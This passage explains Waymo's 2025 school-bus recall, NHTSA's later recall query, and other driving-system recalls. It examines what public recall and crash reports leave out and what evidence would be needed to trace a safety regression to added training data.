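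Atlanta's public schools had counted six violations since May in which Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by 19 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

Waymo described the fault in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car could stop for a school bus, determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Waymo states that the behaviour appeared only with this release.

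This is the best-documented regression on a safety-critical case in a deployed driving system. An old feature mishandled the output of a changed component, much as the driving policy in Li, Xiao and colleagues' simulator failed when they replaced the perception model. The new predictions may even have been more accurate on average. But Waymo doesn't state whether it retrained a network, added data or redesigned the method, and it left the section for the cause blank. The fault it describes was in the car's decision after stopping, not in its detection of the bus. Any of Atlanta's six cases that happened before the August release must also have had another cause.

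Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, when they looked into why cars were passing school buses more often. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and says every affected car had it by 17 November. A week later Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo filed one on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It reported no collisions and 12 citations related to the fault.

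### Did the fix fail?

According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, Austin's school district complained that five of the 19 violations there came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure it about software updates. Cars still waiting for the fix may explain some of those five, but not another violation on 19 December. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reported that this one brought the number recorded by the Austin buses' cameras to at least 22. Waymo replied that its performance had improved materially since the update. It had also worked with the district to record buses' light patterns in various conditions, but it didn't say whether it had used the recordings as training data.

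In at least one later case, a person made the decisive mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator. A more confident vision system might not have needed the assistant's answer, but retraining the system would not prevent the assistant's mistakes when it did.

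On Friday 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy works. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and NHTSA opened it because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

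Neither side's figure is strong evidence without the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year, including roughly nine months of school, passed between the fix and the query. If the cars met buses equally often in each school month, the rate of violations could have fallen by three-quarters after the fix and most incidents would still have come after it. Citations are also an incomplete count. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the two school districts had counted 25 violations by 19 November 2025, although some of those may have had other causes. The schools were also closed for more than two of the eight months in which Waymo received no citations.

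Even if NHTSA finds that the fix failed, that would not show that the added data did harm. The fix fails if the cars still pass school buses too often, even if they do so less than before. Added data does harm if it makes the cars worse at handling some hazard than they would have been without it. The August release may fit that description, but nothing public suggests that the November release does.

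A fix can work but break something else, and outsiders have difficulty ruling this out. In an interview about an earlier recall of self-driving software, the engineer Missy Cummings told the journalist Nyce "We don't know how to do that" about checking that a software fix works and adds no new safety problem.

### What recall reports disclose

Two other recall reports contain even less detail than Waymo's. In May 2025, a Rivian with its highway assistant on hit the car ahead at 6 mph after what the company calls a "misclassification"; the driver hadn't braked either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), Rivian describes the remedy only as changes to how the software classifies objects in extremely rare circumstances. Rivian could have retrained a network, changed a threshold or written a rule by hand.

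The other recall followed two groups of incidents on American freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on one day in May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This explanation doesn't establish whether the vision system failed.

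The range of software versions in a recall is a better clue:

| Recall | Software affected | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, false braking (2021) | A single version | Lost communication between two chips |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | Releases from 20 August until the fix of 5 November | Section blank; the description blames a changed prediction method |
| Rivian, low-speed collision (2025) | Every version before the fix | Section blank; "misclassification" |
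| Waymo, freeway construction (2026) | Fifth-generation system, March 2022 to May 2026 | Section blank; wrong priorities, failed recognition or both |

When a company names the first faulty version, as Tesla did for the false braking and Waymo did for the school buses, the fault is a regression. When it lists every version before the fix, the weakness was probably there all along, though a company that never tested its older versions for the fault would also have to list them all.

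### What crash reports leave out

Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. The current rules, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), apply if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. Companies must report a driver assistance crash only if someone also died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a person outside a car, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars, they must also report most crashes that cause property damage. Companies don't have to report when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or detects a child late and just misses them.

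A company can ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting the reports for three more years. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) supported the extension but objected to the redactions, since the written accounts help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred. The software version matters more for tracing a regression, because without it nobody outside the company and NHTSA can sort crashes into those before and after an update.

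Outsiders learned about the school bus violations largely because Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Few hazards are recorded independently like this. If a car fails to detect a half-hidden pedestrian who steps back in time, the only evidence may be in the company's own recordings, and its software may not have flagged the moment. When a hospital's software misses a collapsed lung, staff may not be able to tell whether an update caused the miss unless someone runs the previous version on the same X-ray.

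Overall safety figures don't show whether new training data made a system worse at safety-critical cases. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure compares the cars with human drivers, not with Waymo's earlier software, and it doesn't count incidents in which a car drives past a school bus without injuring anyone.

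### What it would take to trace a cause

NHTSA can demand far more in an investigation than it publishes. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo for the software version in every school bus incident, in enough detail to identify each update. It also asked for test results and for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the reason and the versions before and after. And it asked how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, a figure missing from both NHTSA's and Waymo's public statements. NHTSA could combine that figure with the dates of each update to estimate how often each version broke the rule.

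The letter's definition of the driving system includes "data", so Waymo would arguably have to report a changed training set as a change to the system, though none of the letter's questions mentions training data. Waymo can request confidential treatment for its answers, so the public might never see them.

To trace a regression to an addition of data, an investigator would need four things that public reports don't contain:

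- **The identity of each trained network in the car.** One software release can contain several networks, and an update may change only some of them.
- **A replay of the incident through the previous version.** Replaying similar scenes as well would show whether the failure is more than one unlucky flip.
- **A full list of what changed between the two versions.** This includes code, network design, length of training and labelling rules as well as the added data, with counts by source and label.
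- **Results from copies trained with and without the added data.** As in the repeated training runs described earlier, everything else has to stay the same.

For Waymo's August release, the last item would mean training copies of the new prediction method on the old data, assuming that the method is a trained network and that the data changed too. If those copies also drove away from the recorded school buses, the change of method would be the cause. If they stayed stopped while copies trained on the new data drove away, Waymo would have the first documented case of added data making a deployed system worse at a safety-critical task. The company could give a regulator those results and counts of the added recordings without handing over the recordings themselves.
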